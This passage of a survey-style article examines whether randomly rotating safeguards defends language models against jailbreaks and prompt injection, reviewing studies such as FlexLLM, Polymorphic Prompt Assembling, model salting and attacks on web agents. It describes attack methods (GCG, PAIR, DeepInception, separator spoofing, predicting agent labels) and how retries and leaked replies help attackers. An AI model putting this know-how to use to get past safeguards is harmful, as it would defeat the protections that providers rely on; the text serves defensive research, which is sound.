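Suppose an attacker has one altered picture that fools exactly one of five networks. If the defender picks a network at random and keeps it, the picture has a 20% chance of working, and sending it again makes no difference. Drawing a new network each time weakens the defence in this case, because the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises with every attempt, as it did against a memory address redrawn among five locations.

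Redrawing memory addresses helped the defender slightly because that attacker could otherwise try every location. Similarly, an attacker with five altered pictures, one for each network, could try them all against a fixed network. Compared with staying fixed, switching is worse for the defender when the attacker has one attack and slightly better when the attacker has one for every member of the set.

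Lucas and colleagues also tested how much randomness contributes to the robustness of random defences by fixing the random numbers in three of them and repeating the attacks. One was randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. With about five or more copies, the fixed version was as robust as the random one, because the protection came from the vote. A second defence also performed almost identically when its random numbers were fixed.

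The third, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with an image-generating model, did benefit from some variety. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise each time, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns and 67% with only one. A fixed cycle of three patterns worked as well as fresh noise.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a defender can usually replace a random classifier with a majority vote over classifiers drawn from it in advance and get closely related robustness, which suggests that fixed versions can do well. The number of classifiers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. The majority vote also gives the same picture the same label every time, which matters for important decisions.

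### Randomized classifiers in 2026

Drawing one classifier at random has not become a standard defence. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes two broad approaches to robust classification, adversarial training and randomized smoothing. Smoothing combines the results of many random draws and doesn't depend on keeping any of them secret. *CEAR* (2026) extends smoothing to several networks. It runs all of them on noisy copies of a picture, combines their answers and gives no answer when the evidence is too weak to guarantee a label.

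Research on random selection continues. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) combines work on classifier randomization with work on ensembles, which are sets of models used together. But the limits that Dbouk and Shanbhag proved apply to any method that draws one classifier from a set, however the classifiers are trained.

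The image experiments are a harsher test than jailbreaking in one way, because their attackers can see inside the model and most jailbreakers can't. Gao and colleagues say randomness makes attacks harder for someone who has no inside access and can send only a few queries. They found no evidence that random changes to the image work against an attacker with full access.

An attacker without access can still practise on other models and hope the attack transfers, and text classifiers offer little protection against this. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers altered texts to fool one classifier. The texts fooled it every time and also fooled two classifiers of different designs 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. A defender who chose among the three with equal probability would have stopped only about 8% of those attacks.

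Whether switching works therefore depends mainly on whether one attack can beat most of the set. To find out, a provider would have to let testers develop jailbreaks against the whole set at once. Testing whether jailbreaks that beat one safeguard also beat the others isn't enough. The three networks with different weaknesses would have passed that test easily, but an attack designed for all of them still succeeded on 85% of draws.

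## Language models with rotating prompts and decoding settings

Most language-model defences that switch at random vary something that takes almost no computation to change, such as the system prompt or the decoding settings, so they can make a new random choice for every request. It is hard to tell whether they would withstand a jailbreaker who learns, because nearly all the published tests used attacks prepared in advance.

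### How decoding settings change a reply

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a decoding step then draws one of the words. (Models really work with fragments of words, but whole words make the example easier to follow.) Three settings shape the draw:

- Temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. The decoding step raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
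- Top-*k* keeps only the *k* likeliest words.
- Top-*p* keeps the shortest list of likeliest words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

Suppose that after some jailbreak, a model gives 60% probability to "However", which would begin a refusal, 30% to "Here's", which would begin an answer, and 10% to a third word.

| Setting | "However" | "Here's" | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all words kept | 60% | 30% | 10% |
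| Temperature 0.5, all words kept | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature 1, top-*p* of 0.7 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-*k* of 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first words of a reply often determine the rest, so the same request can get a refusal under one setting and an answer under another. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) gives an example in which one jailbreak led to "Here's" under one group of settings and "However" under another. But it shows only one reply for each group, and both groups involve chance, so the example can't prove that the settings caused the difference.

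### FlexLLM's algorithm

FlexLLM is a moving target defence for companies that rent a language model from a provider such as OpenAI. These companies can't retrain the model, but they can choose its system prompt and decoding settings. FlexLLM picks both at random every time the model runs.

The defence prepares its decoding settings in four steps:

1. It lists every combination of 19 temperatures, seven values of top-*p*, six values of top-*k* and five limits on the length of the reply, which makes 3,990 combinations.
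2. It sends the model harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard test collection, under every combination, and counts the replies that contain "I'm sorry".
3. It gives each combination a weight of 1/(refusals + 1) and rescales the weights into probabilities.
4. It adds new combinations close to the existing ones, to widen the choice.

The defence also prepares a pool of system prompts. ChatGPT rephrases a short standard prompt, changing up to ten words, and the defence keeps the versions that do well on AdvBench. It draws from both pools for each request.

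The weighting in the third step is puzzling because it favours the settings that refused least. Suppose the defence tests three settings on 50 harmful prompts, and they refuse 49, 9 and 0 of them. Their weights are then 1/50, 1/10 and 1. After rescaling, FlexLLM would use the setting that refused nothing 89% of the time and the safest setting less than 2% of the time. It would refuse about 3% of the prompts, compared with 39% if it used the three settings equally.

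Chen and colleagues explain that the step avoids settings that are too cautious to be useful. That reason would suit harmless prompts, but these prompts are harmful, and the defence is meant to make the model refuse them. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat "I'm sorry" as the sign of a failed attack and describe the count as a way to find the less secure settings, which would require the opposite weighting. The printed formula may be inverted.

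### FlexLLM against prepared attacks

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the defended model, and instead develops jailbreaks on an open-source model and hopes that they transfer. They tested FlexLLM with ready-made attack prompts from an earlier paper about a different defence, so the attacks had never been adapted to FlexLLM. Three of the four attacks used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. The researchers had also used AdvBench to choose FlexLLM's settings and prompts, which means the defence had been tuned on material closely related to these requests.

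The FlexLLM paper tested five small open models. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 0.33 on Dolphin, an uncensored model, but only 0.09 on Vicuna, 0.03 on Llama 2, and zero on Guanaco and Falcon. Only Dolphin's rate was high enough for a defence to lower it much. FlexLLM reduced the average to 0.15 on Dolphin, 0.03 on Vicuna and 0.01 on Llama 2.

An ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, gives a better idea of what the randomness contributed. Chen and colleagues compared the full method with a version that drew its decoding settings at random each time and one that kept a single setting. These are the success rates on Dolphin:

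| Attack | Random settings | One fixed setting | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a second language model revises the prompt) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| AutoDAN (mutates and recombines prompts) | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| GCG (searches for text using the model's gradients) | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| DeepInception (wraps the request in layers of fiction) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.00 |

Random settings did slightly worse than the fixed setting against two of the attacks and better against the other two. The average across the four attacks was 0.49 with random settings, 0.51 with the fixed setting and 0.15 with the full method. Over all five models, the attacks' average success rate was 14.9% with random settings, 16.0% with a fixed one and 4.0% with the full method.

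Falcon is the exception. Random settings beat the fixed one against all four attacks, averaging 0.04 compared with 0.11. But drawing settings at random gives roughly the average performance of all of them, so the result depends on how good a fixed setting the researchers happened to pick.

On Dolphin, both simplified versions also did worse than no defence. In the main comparison, the four attacks succeeded against the undefended model at rates of 0.56, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.10, all lower than with random settings.

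The full method adds selection by favouring certain decoding settings and keeping only system prompts that have passed a test. This selection seems to have produced the improvement. The ablation can't separate the effect of the settings from that of the prompts, because it includes no version with only one of them, although Chen and colleagues built such versions and measured their speed. If FlexLLM really used the printed formula, which favours settings that refuse less, the system prompts presumably account for the whole improvement.

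The natural next comparison would be with the best single combination of prompt and decoding setting, used every time. On a fixed list of attacks, a random mix performs at the average of its members, so a defender who had found the best combination would lose protection by rotating away from it, at least until attackers started to adapt.

### Discrepancies in FlexLLM's results

Two sets of results for the full method on Dolphin list the same rates in the same order, 0.32, 0.10, 0.16 and 0.00, but match them to different attacks. In the main comparison, the rates are for PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG and DeepInception, respectively. In a later test, they are for DeepInception, GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. It looks as if someone reordered the attacks without moving the figures. The average is the same either way, but a reader can't tell whether the defence completely stopped DeepInception or AutoDAN.

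The paper's headline claim, that the success rate fell from 74% to 0%, is also easy to misread. The 74% appears to be the rate for the DeepInception attack on the Dolphin model under a rival defence that splits words into smaller pieces. With no defence, the attack succeeded 10% of the time.

The later test used a "decoding-aware" attack, which also searches for the decoding settings that make the model most vulnerable. This raised the average success rate against undefended Dolphin from 0.20 to 0.33, while FlexLLM's figures didn't change. That is a real advantage, but a provider could presumably get it without randomness by not letting users change the settings. Against the ordinary attacks, FlexLLM helped Dolphin much less, lowering the average success rate from 0.20 to about 0.15.

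Chen and colleagues tested FlexLLM against one adaptive attack. The defence detects refusals by looking for "I'm sorry", so an attacker could tell the model to avoid those words. Neither GCG nor AutoDAN ever succeeded against Llama 2 under this condition, but neither had succeeded without a defence either, so there were no successful attacks for FlexLLM to prevent.

An attacker who simply sent the same prompt again might do better, as with the random image classifiers that Lucas and colleagues studied. If a prepared jailbreak works under one setting in ten, a provider that draws a new setting for each request will let it through at least once in 20 tries with a probability of 88%. Random drawing would then be doing the decoding-aware attacker's search for free. (Temperature also affects how much an attacker can learn from each reply, quite apart from whether the reply is harmful.)

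### Drawing among several models' answers

A year earlier, in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) built a system that uses more computation. It collects answers from several models, filters out the unsafe and unresponsive ones, and picks at random among the rest. In tests with eight chatbots and existing adversarial queries, the attack success rate fell from 37.5% to 0%, and the share of queries refused fell from 50% to 0%.

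Reading notes on *Jailbreaker in Jail* list its chatbots as ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, Google's Bard, an Anthropic model and several versions of Llama. Other notes on the paper describe a filter that combines a toxicity score from an outside service with a model that rates the quality of each answer.

The starting rates are exactly three eighths and four eighths, and there were eight chatbots. The rates may therefore be shares of the chatbots that gave in or refused, rather than shares of a long list of attempts. If so, there is very little evidence for the fall to zero.

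The design is also closer to stacking than to switching, because every answer passes through the filter before the draw. The draw can improve safety only when the filter misses a harmful answer, since otherwise all the remaining answers are safe. Suppose three of eight answers are harmful and the filter catches two of them. Six answers remain, and the user has a 1/6 chance of getting the harmful one. A filter that caught all three would reduce that chance to zero, and without any filter it would be 3/8.

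*SecInfer* (2025) takes this approach further to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. It uses varied system prompts and random decoding to get several answers to the same request, then combines them, for instance by grouping answers with similar meanings or asking a language model to judge them. The randomness here serves to vary the answers and doesn't need to be secret. Both designs take more computation than randomly choosing one safeguard, because they generate several answers to each request.

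### Salting each copy of a model

Many companies build their chatbots on the same few models, so an attacker can prepare a jailbreak once and use it against all of them. *Locking it down* (Vörös, 2025), a report from the security company Sophos, compares this to an old problem with passwords. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, and attackers used to prepare tables of the scrambled versions of millions of common passwords. Salting, which adds a few different characters to each password before scrambling it, made those tables useless. Vörös applies the idea to language models by altering each company's copy so that jailbreaks prepared on the original no longer work.

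The alteration targets the model's internal representation of refusal. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow pointing in some direction. Earlier research had found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses. Vörös finds this direction by averaging the numbers separately for harmful and harmless requests and taking the difference.

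Further training then rewards good answers and appropriate refusals as usual, but also penalizes the model whenever its internal activations for a harmful request align with the original refusal direction. The model therefore has to keep refusing through a different internal mechanism. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, hardly changes the refusal direction.

Vörös tested this on two small models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, using 300 prepared GCG jailbreaks for each, all of which worked on the original models. After salting, the success rate was 2.75% on Llama 2 and 1.35% on Vicuna, while scores on a general knowledge test didn't change noticeably. On Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning or a different system prompt still left the success rate at about 40% to 60%.

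About half of the jailbreaks developed under one system prompt still worked under another, which limits the protection a provider can get by switching among prompts. The prompts behave more like overlapping radio channels than separate ones. FlexLLM's pool may have the same problem, since its prompts are light rewordings of a single sentence.

Salting doesn't involve switching either, because each company keeps the one altered model it gets. An attacker who can query that copy can still learn its weaknesses. Vörös tested the salted models only against jailbreaks optimized for the original models and leaves other kinds of attack to future work.

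It also isn't clear that one salted copy would be safe from jailbreaks made for another. Password salts work because each one is random, but the training penalty in Vörös's method contains no random number and pushes every copy away from the same direction. Vörös suggests that the penalty effectively reverses that direction. If it did so in every copy, a jailbreak optimized on one salted model might work on many others. Before switching among salted models, a provider would have to test whether attacks developed on one salted copy work on the others.

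### Random separators against prompt injection

Randomness can help defend against prompt injection because some of these attacks depend on guessing a piece of text. An application often places separators, such as brackets or a row of symbols, around the material that a model should treat as data, and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the separators can insert a copy of the closing one, so that the model takes whatever follows as a genuine instruction.

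*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) introduces Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA), which draws a new pair of separators from a prepared list for every request. PPA can also vary the wording of the system prompt, and it adds only 0.06 milliseconds to each request.

Their analysis of its strength applies to switching in general. Suppose the attacker knows all *n* pairs of separators and guesses one. With probability 1/*n* the guess is right and the attack gets past the separators. Otherwise the attack still has some chance, *P*ᵢ, of working anyway. The total chance of success is

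*P* = 1/*n* + (*n* − 1)/*n* × *P*ᵢ

For safeguards, *P*ᵢ would be the rate at which jailbreaks transfer. The next table shows what the formula gives for sets of different sizes.

| Members of the set | 1% of attacks transfer | 5% transfer | 50% transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.8% | 24% | 60% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 5.1% | 50.05% |

With little transfer, adding members lowers *P* a great deal at first, until it gets close to *P*ᵢ, below which it can never fall. The last column is close to what Vörös measured for a changed system prompt, and in that column having a thousand prompts instead of a hundred makes little difference.

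Wang and colleagues therefore tried to lower *P*ᵢ as well as increase *n*. They tested 100 separators against strong attacks and kept the 20 that failed less than 20% of the time. Over several rounds, a language model then produced variations on the best ones, yielding 84 separators with an average failure rate of at most 5%. Long, repetitive markers with explicit labels such as "BEGIN" worked best. No emoji separator had a failure rate below 10%.

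The wording around the separators mattered even more. With the same list of separators, five versions of the system prompt gave success rates from 21% to 95% on GPT-3.5, though all five told the model where the user's text began and ended. A provider that rotated among them would have done far worse than one that always used the best version.

For the main test, Wang and colleagues used the best separators and wording in an application that summarizes text. They prepared 1,200 attacks of 12 types and tried each five times. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 1.8% of attempts on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.

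These rates are low, but the test doesn't include the same attacks against one good separator used every time, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from the random draw and how much from the careful choice of separators. FlexLLM has the same problem. A random draw should help most when an attacker can discover a separator and use it later, but the attacks here were fixed, so the attacker had no chance to do this. Wang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

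Two types of attack were exceptions on Llama 3. Attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33% of the time, and attacks that told it to disregard earlier instructions succeeded 25% of the time. Neither type depends on guessing where the data ends, so hiding the separators does little against them.

### A new separator for every request

If a reply reveals one of the 84 separators on the list, the attacker can save it and wait for it to come up again. A provider's set of safeguards would have the same weakness. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) point out in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* that the list is public anyway, because the software is open source. In one run of 100 requests, the original method used the same separator pair eight times.

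Their version makes a new pair of separators for each request. It combines the time, a session number and a random value, scrambles them and puts 24 characters of the result into each separator. That allows about 8 × 10²⁸ possible codes, so a repeat is practically impossible and a leaked separator is useless afterwards. But a provider can only copy this method where it can generate new variants automatically, and it can't build and test a new output filter for every request.

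Dorzhiev and Liu tested 16 prepared prompts on Llama 3.3. One of them, which combined disguised spelling with false urgency, succeeded 88% of the time with the fixed list and 38% with new separators. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its success rate fell from 45% to 38%, which could be chance. An attack that split its instructions into pieces fell from 87% to 13% on Llama 3.3, although with only 30 attempts in each condition.

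The fall from 88% to 38% is hard to attribute to unpredictability. No separator leaked in any of the 400 runs with the two most heavily tested attacks, and the attack prompts never changed, so no attack was reusing an old separator. The new separators may be easier for Llama 3.3 to recognize because they are long and have explicit labels, the two features that Wang and colleagues had found most effective. Testing one fixed separator in the same style would have distinguished between these explanations.

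The leakage results test the idea better. One prompt got the model to reveal its separators in 47% of runs with the fixed list and in none with new separators. Another prompt asked the model to repeat the separators, and it did so every time under both methods. An attacker can use a separator leaked from the fixed list indefinitely, but a leaked separator is useless on the next request if the application makes a new one each time.

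### Secrets that ordinary software checks

Random labels seem to have stopped one attack on a commercial product. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examines web agents, which are language models that operate a browser for a user. The agent's software labels each button and link on a page, the model picks a label, and the software clicks the matching item. An attacker who can predict the labels can plant text on the page that tricks the model into picking the wrong one.

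The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, which numbered the items in order. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gave each item a random code at run time. An eight-character code like the one in the paper's example has about 4.3 billion possible values, and planted text must name the right one to lead to the intended button.

Separators are a less exact test. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* also reports that language models accept imitation separators that are only roughly right, including ones that an ordinary program would reject. Ordinary software requires an exact match, but a language model interprets a separator and may accept a similar one. This is one reason for *P*ᵢ to be greater than zero in Wang and colleagues' formula.

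Jailbreaks are more like imitation separators than like labels, because no exact code decides whether a safeguard blocks a request. A wording that beats one safeguard may well be close enough to beat another. The success of random labels in ChatGPT Atlas is good evidence that hiding an exact value works, as it does with memory addresses, but it is only weak evidence that rotating safeguards works when they all judge the meaning of the same text.

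### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

The difference between prepared and adaptive attacks matters even more than usual when testing random switching, because switching is meant to disrupt an attacker's learning, and an attacker using a fixed list of prompts isn't learning. Tests with prepared attacks can show whether the individual safeguards are good and whether attacks developed elsewhere transfer to them, but not whether switching at random slows down an attacker who is studying the system.

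*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a system that starts without any security rules and adds them as it handles requests. Two automated attackers tested the system by sending it prompts, reading its replies and revising the prompts, with a fixed number of queries for each harmful request. The same test would work for a system that picks its safeguards at random.

Research on power grids has tested attackers who learn from a changing defence, though not by trial and error against a language model. In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026), an attacker trained a neural network on past measurements from a grid whose operator kept changing its settings. The operator's detection rate fell as the attacker collected more measurements.

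The closest result for language models comes from a defence that uses two versions of a check together. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) studies guard models that choose between fixed options, such as allowing or blocking an action. One defence asks the guard the same question twice with different labels for the options and looks for disagreement. It became less effective when the attacker searched for text that made both versions allow the action instead of only one. An attack that beats both versions would also beat a random choice between them, whichever one the draw selected. (Another defence in the same study never failed under the original attack but failed every time on four of five models once the attacker adapted to it.)

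So an attacker can sometimes optimize against two versions of a language-model safeguard at once, as Dbouk and Shanbhag's attacker did against several image classifiers. The result doesn't show how much harder this gets with five or ten versions, or when the attacker sees the reply from only one randomly chosen version at a time.

To measure the benefit of switching, researchers would have to give an adaptive attacker the same number of attempts against the rotating set and against its best member alone, and let the attacker repeat promising prompts. FlexLLM's ablation compares random and fixed settings but uses prepared prompts. The test in *Self-Evolving Defense* uses attackers who learn but has no random rotation. None of the switching systems described here comes with results from a test that compares random and fixed settings against attackers who learn.

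## What an attacker gains from reading the model's replies

Switching safeguards at random makes sense if attackers learn from refusals, but it helps little if they learn very little from them. Two studies measured how much replies help an attacker, and their results seem to conflict. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) found that attackers needed far fewer queries when the replies revealed more. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) found that an attacker succeeded almost as often when it could not see the replies at all.

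### Information in bits

Kaneko and Baldwin value a reply by its mutual information with something the attacker wants to know. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *T* is the unknown and *Z* is what the attacker sees, then

*I*(*Z*; *T*) = uncertainty about *T* before seeing *Z* − average uncertainty about *T* afterwards

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If "yes" has probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

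*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 when *p* is 1/2, 0.47 when one answer is 90% likely, and 0 when the answer is certain.

Suppose an attacker thinks a chatbot is equally likely to have an output check or not. A reply that reveals which is true gives the attacker 1 bit of information. A reply that points to the right answer nine times in ten leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it gives 0.53 bits, and one that is right only half the time gives none.

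### Queries needed at four levels of disclosure

In Kaneko and Baldwin's jailbreak experiments, *T* is whether the attempt succeeded. They also studied attacks that extract a hidden system prompt or recover text a model has been trained to forget. They tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4, and allowed each attack up to 2,000 queries.

At the lowest level of disclosure, the attacker saw only the answer. The second level added the model's probabilities for the words it wrote, which some providers offer to developers. The third instead added the model's visible reasoning, and the fourth showed everything. Attackers needed about a thousand queries with answers alone, about a hundred with probabilities and a few dozen with visible reasoning. (These are round figures. Elsewhere the paper puts the saving from the extra signals at between ten and a hundred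 times.)

Kaneko and Baldwin estimated how many bits of information each kind of reply contained by training a small neural network to measure how closely replies were related to outcomes. For adaptive attacks, the number of queries was inversely proportional to the number of bits, so an attacker with half as much information per reply needed twice as many queries. On a graph with logarithmic scales, exact inverse proportion gives a slope of −1, and the measured slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03.

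The pattern disappeared when the attacker only paraphrased the same request until one version worked. With this attacker, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, and showing the probabilities made no difference because it didn't use them.

More random sampling also leaked more information to attackers. Kaneko and Baldwin varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 and top-*p* from 0.5 to 0.95, and attackers needed fewer queries at the higher settings. A wider range of replies exposes more of what the model might say. A defence like FlexLLM, which draws its decoding settings at random, could therefore make some replies less predictable but more useful to an attacker.

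Drawing the safeguard at random reduces what an attacker learns from a refusal, but not from a success. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a certain wording beats safeguard A, and knows that the other four safeguards would block it. If A is always in force, the attacker learns from one reply whether the wording beats it, which is 1 bit of information. If the provider draws one of the five for each request, a reply gives only 0.11 bits on average, because a refusal probably came from one of the other four. A success still shows that the wording beats A, and it also gives the attacker the answer to the request.

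### Testing the lower bound

Kaneko and Baldwin present a proof that no attacker can beat the inverse relation. If *e* is the error the attacker will tolerate and *I* is the number of bits leaked per query, they give the minimum number of queries as

*N* ≥ log₂(1/*e*) / *I*

The formula can't be right in general. If a target is yes or no with equal odds, and a single reply reveals it exactly, then *I* is 1. For an error of 1%, the formula gives log₂(100), or about 6.6, which means at least seven queries, even though the attacker needs only one.

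The formula also fails when replies are unreliable. In the next table, the attacker asks the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, gets replies with independent errors and accepts the majority answer. The tolerated error is again 1%.

| Chance that each reply is right | Bits per reply | Minimum from the formula | Replies that are actually enough | Minimum from Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
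| 100% | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 36 | 19 | 5 |

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how well anyone can guess an unknown from limited information. For this kind of target, it gives *N* ≥ (1 − *H*(*e*)) / *I*, which is 0.92/*I* for an error of 1%. Kaneko and Baldwin instead note that the remaining uncertainty is below log₂(1/*e*), and conclude that the attacker must have gathered at least log₂(1/*e*) bits. That doesn't follow, because at a 1% error the attacker would have to gather 6.6 bits about a question that contained only one.

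A more basic difficulty with applying any such bound to jailbreaks is that recognizing a success is a different task from finding one. An attacker who can tell with certainty that an attempt failed knows everything about *T* for that attempt, but still has to find a wording that works.

The inverse relation is therefore a pattern observed in these attacks on these models, and some of it might arise without any learning. A reply can reveal no more about success than the attacker's uncertainty about it, which is small when success is rare. That uncertainty is 0.081 bits if one attempt in 100 succeeds and 0.011 bits if one in 1,000 does. An attacker who learned nothing would need 100 attempts on average in the first case and 1,000 in the second, so the number of attempts would rise tenfold while the most a reply could reveal fell about sevenfold. This can't be the whole explanation, because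 the paraphrasing attacks didn't show the pattern. Showing the attacker probabilities or reasoning also greatly reduced the number of queries, even though it didn't make the model itself any weaker.

### An attacker who never sees the replies

Bayoumi and colleagues measured the benefit of learning from replies separately from the benefit of retrying. Their attacker was a language model, Mistral-7B, which wrote a prompt, read the reply and revised the prompt, for up to ten attempts on each harmful behaviour. The targets were two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A separate classifier judged whether each reply carried out the behaviour, and the attack stopped at the first success.

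The strongest defence tested was layered. It wrapped the user's message in markers, told the model to treat everything inside them as data, and added a reminder to refuse harmful requests. The same model then reread its reply in a fresh context and replaced the reply with a refusal if it looked harmful.

Bayoumi and colleagues reran the attack on Qwen for 100 behaviours with the replies hidden, so the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed. The table compares the number of behaviours defeated with the result of a fixed benchmark, which allows one prepared prompt per behaviour.

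| Defence | Fixed benchmark | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered | 11 | 41 | 48 |

Without a defence, the attacker that could see the model's replies defeated 39 more behaviours than the benchmark prompts did, and the attacker that could not see them defeated 37 more. Under the layered defence, the corresponding gains were 37 and 30. A defence that worked only by making the replies useless to the attacker would therefore have lowered its total from 72 to 70 if used alone, or from 48 to 41 if added to the layered defence.

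Neither gap is statistically significant. Bayoumi and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the gap, counting only the behaviours where one attacker succeeded and the other failed. The *p*-values were 0.85 without a defence and 0.31 with the layered one. With the layered defence, a gap of seven or more would therefore appear about three times in ten even if reading the replies made no difference.

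However, the sample is too small to show that reading the replies is worthless. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the visible-reply attack with new random numbers, the totals were again 72 and 48, but about a quarter of the behaviours changed outcome. If 25 results in 100 change at random, totals will typically differ by about five between runs, so a real benefit of ten behaviours could easily go undetected.

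The attacker was also weak. Mistral-7B is a small model, and it saw only the first 500 characters of each reply and could look back over only six attempts. A more capable attacker might learn more from the same replies. The hidden-reply test covered only Qwen. On Llama, where the layered defence was much stronger, ten attempts raised the success rate from 4.0% to 11.7% over 300 behaviours, but it is unclear how much of that increase came from reading the replies.

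Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that making refusals less informative is unlikely to help much, and their evidence supports that for an attacker of this kind with ten attempts.

### Retrying without learning

An attacker who learns nothing from the model's replies can still succeed by trying repeatedly, just as an attacker can eventually guess a memory address that keeps changing at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts.

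The same calculation can be compared with Bayoumi and colleagues' results. If every attempt had a 33% chance of eliciting each behaviour from the undefended model, ten attempts would elicit 98% of the behaviours. At 11%, the starting rate under the layered defence, ten attempts would elicit 69%. The attacker that couldn't see the model's replies elicited 70% and 41%, respectively. Luck over repeated attempts could therefore more than account for the increase. The attacker presumably fell short of the calculated figures because some behaviours are much harder to elicit than others. Retrying helps most with requests that the model refuses often but not always.

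An attacker may succeed just by repeating the same request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no jailbreak. In the main benchmark, where the model answered each request once, none counted as a success. They then sampled 100 replies to each request at a standard temperature of 0.8, and a judge based on the Qwen3 model counted 25 of the 50 requests as successes.

A cruder judge, which checked only that a reply contained no refusal phrases, counted all 50. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Taking the best of many replies also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passed 1% of harmless replies, it would pass at least one of 100 harmless replies about 63% of the time. The figure of 25 is therefore uncertain, but it suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

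### How both studies can be right

An attacker with ten attempts can learn far less from the replies than one with 2,000. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, an attacker who saw only answers needed about a thousand queries. If we treat their formula as a rough summary of their data and set the error to 1%, a thousand queries corresponds to about 0.007 bits per reply. Ten such replies would carry less than a tenth of a bit, so hiding them should make little difference.

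The effect of learning can also start small and become large over many attempts. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each reply it reads raises the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points. After ten attempts, it has a 14% chance of having succeeded at least once, compared with 10% for an attacker who never learns. A sample of 100 behaviours would probably be too small to detect that gap. After 50 attempts, the chances are 83% and 39%.

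The two studies also differed in what they hid from or showed to the attacker. Bayoumi and colleagues took away ordinary replies, most of which were refusals. Kaneko and Baldwin's largest savings came from adding probabilities and visible reasoning. An attacker can learn much more from these than from a refusal, because they show how close the model came to answering or why it refused.

How the attacker searches matters too. One of Kaneko and Baldwin's adaptive attacks, GCG, makes many small changes to a string of text and needs a signal to decide which to keep. Without one, it would be changing text blindly. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker writes in ordinary language and already has some idea of what tends to persuade a model, so it can try ten quite different prompts without feedback. Their hidden-reply attacker was therefore a stronger opponent than one that only paraphrases a single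 request. (Kaneko and Baldwin also used PAIR, the method on which Bayoumi and colleagues based their attacker, but their slopes combine the results of several attacks.)

One attacker defeated 72 behaviours out of 100 in ten attempts, while others needed a thousand queries. These results can be consistent because Kaneko and Baldwin measured how many queries it took to reach a target probability of success, and a few difficult requests can dominate that figure. If half the requests succeeded after ten queries and the other half after 1,990, the average would be 1,000, but a ten-attempt test would record a 50% success rate.

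The two studies also used different judges. Kaneko and Baldwin counted a jailbreak as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful in any category, whereas Bayoumi and colleagues' classifier checked for the particular behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of judge can greatly affect the result: attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the refusal-phrase judge, but 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge. The query counts in one of the first two studies therefore can't be compared directly with the success rates in the other.

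The attacker's query budget is probably the most useful part of this explanation for a provider. Hiding information does little against someone who gives up after ten refusals, because most of the danger comes from the attempts themselves. But limiting what each reply reveals could help a good deal against an automated attacker with thousands of queries, especially if the provider would otherwise show probabilities or reasoning.

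### Overlap between defences and carry-over between models

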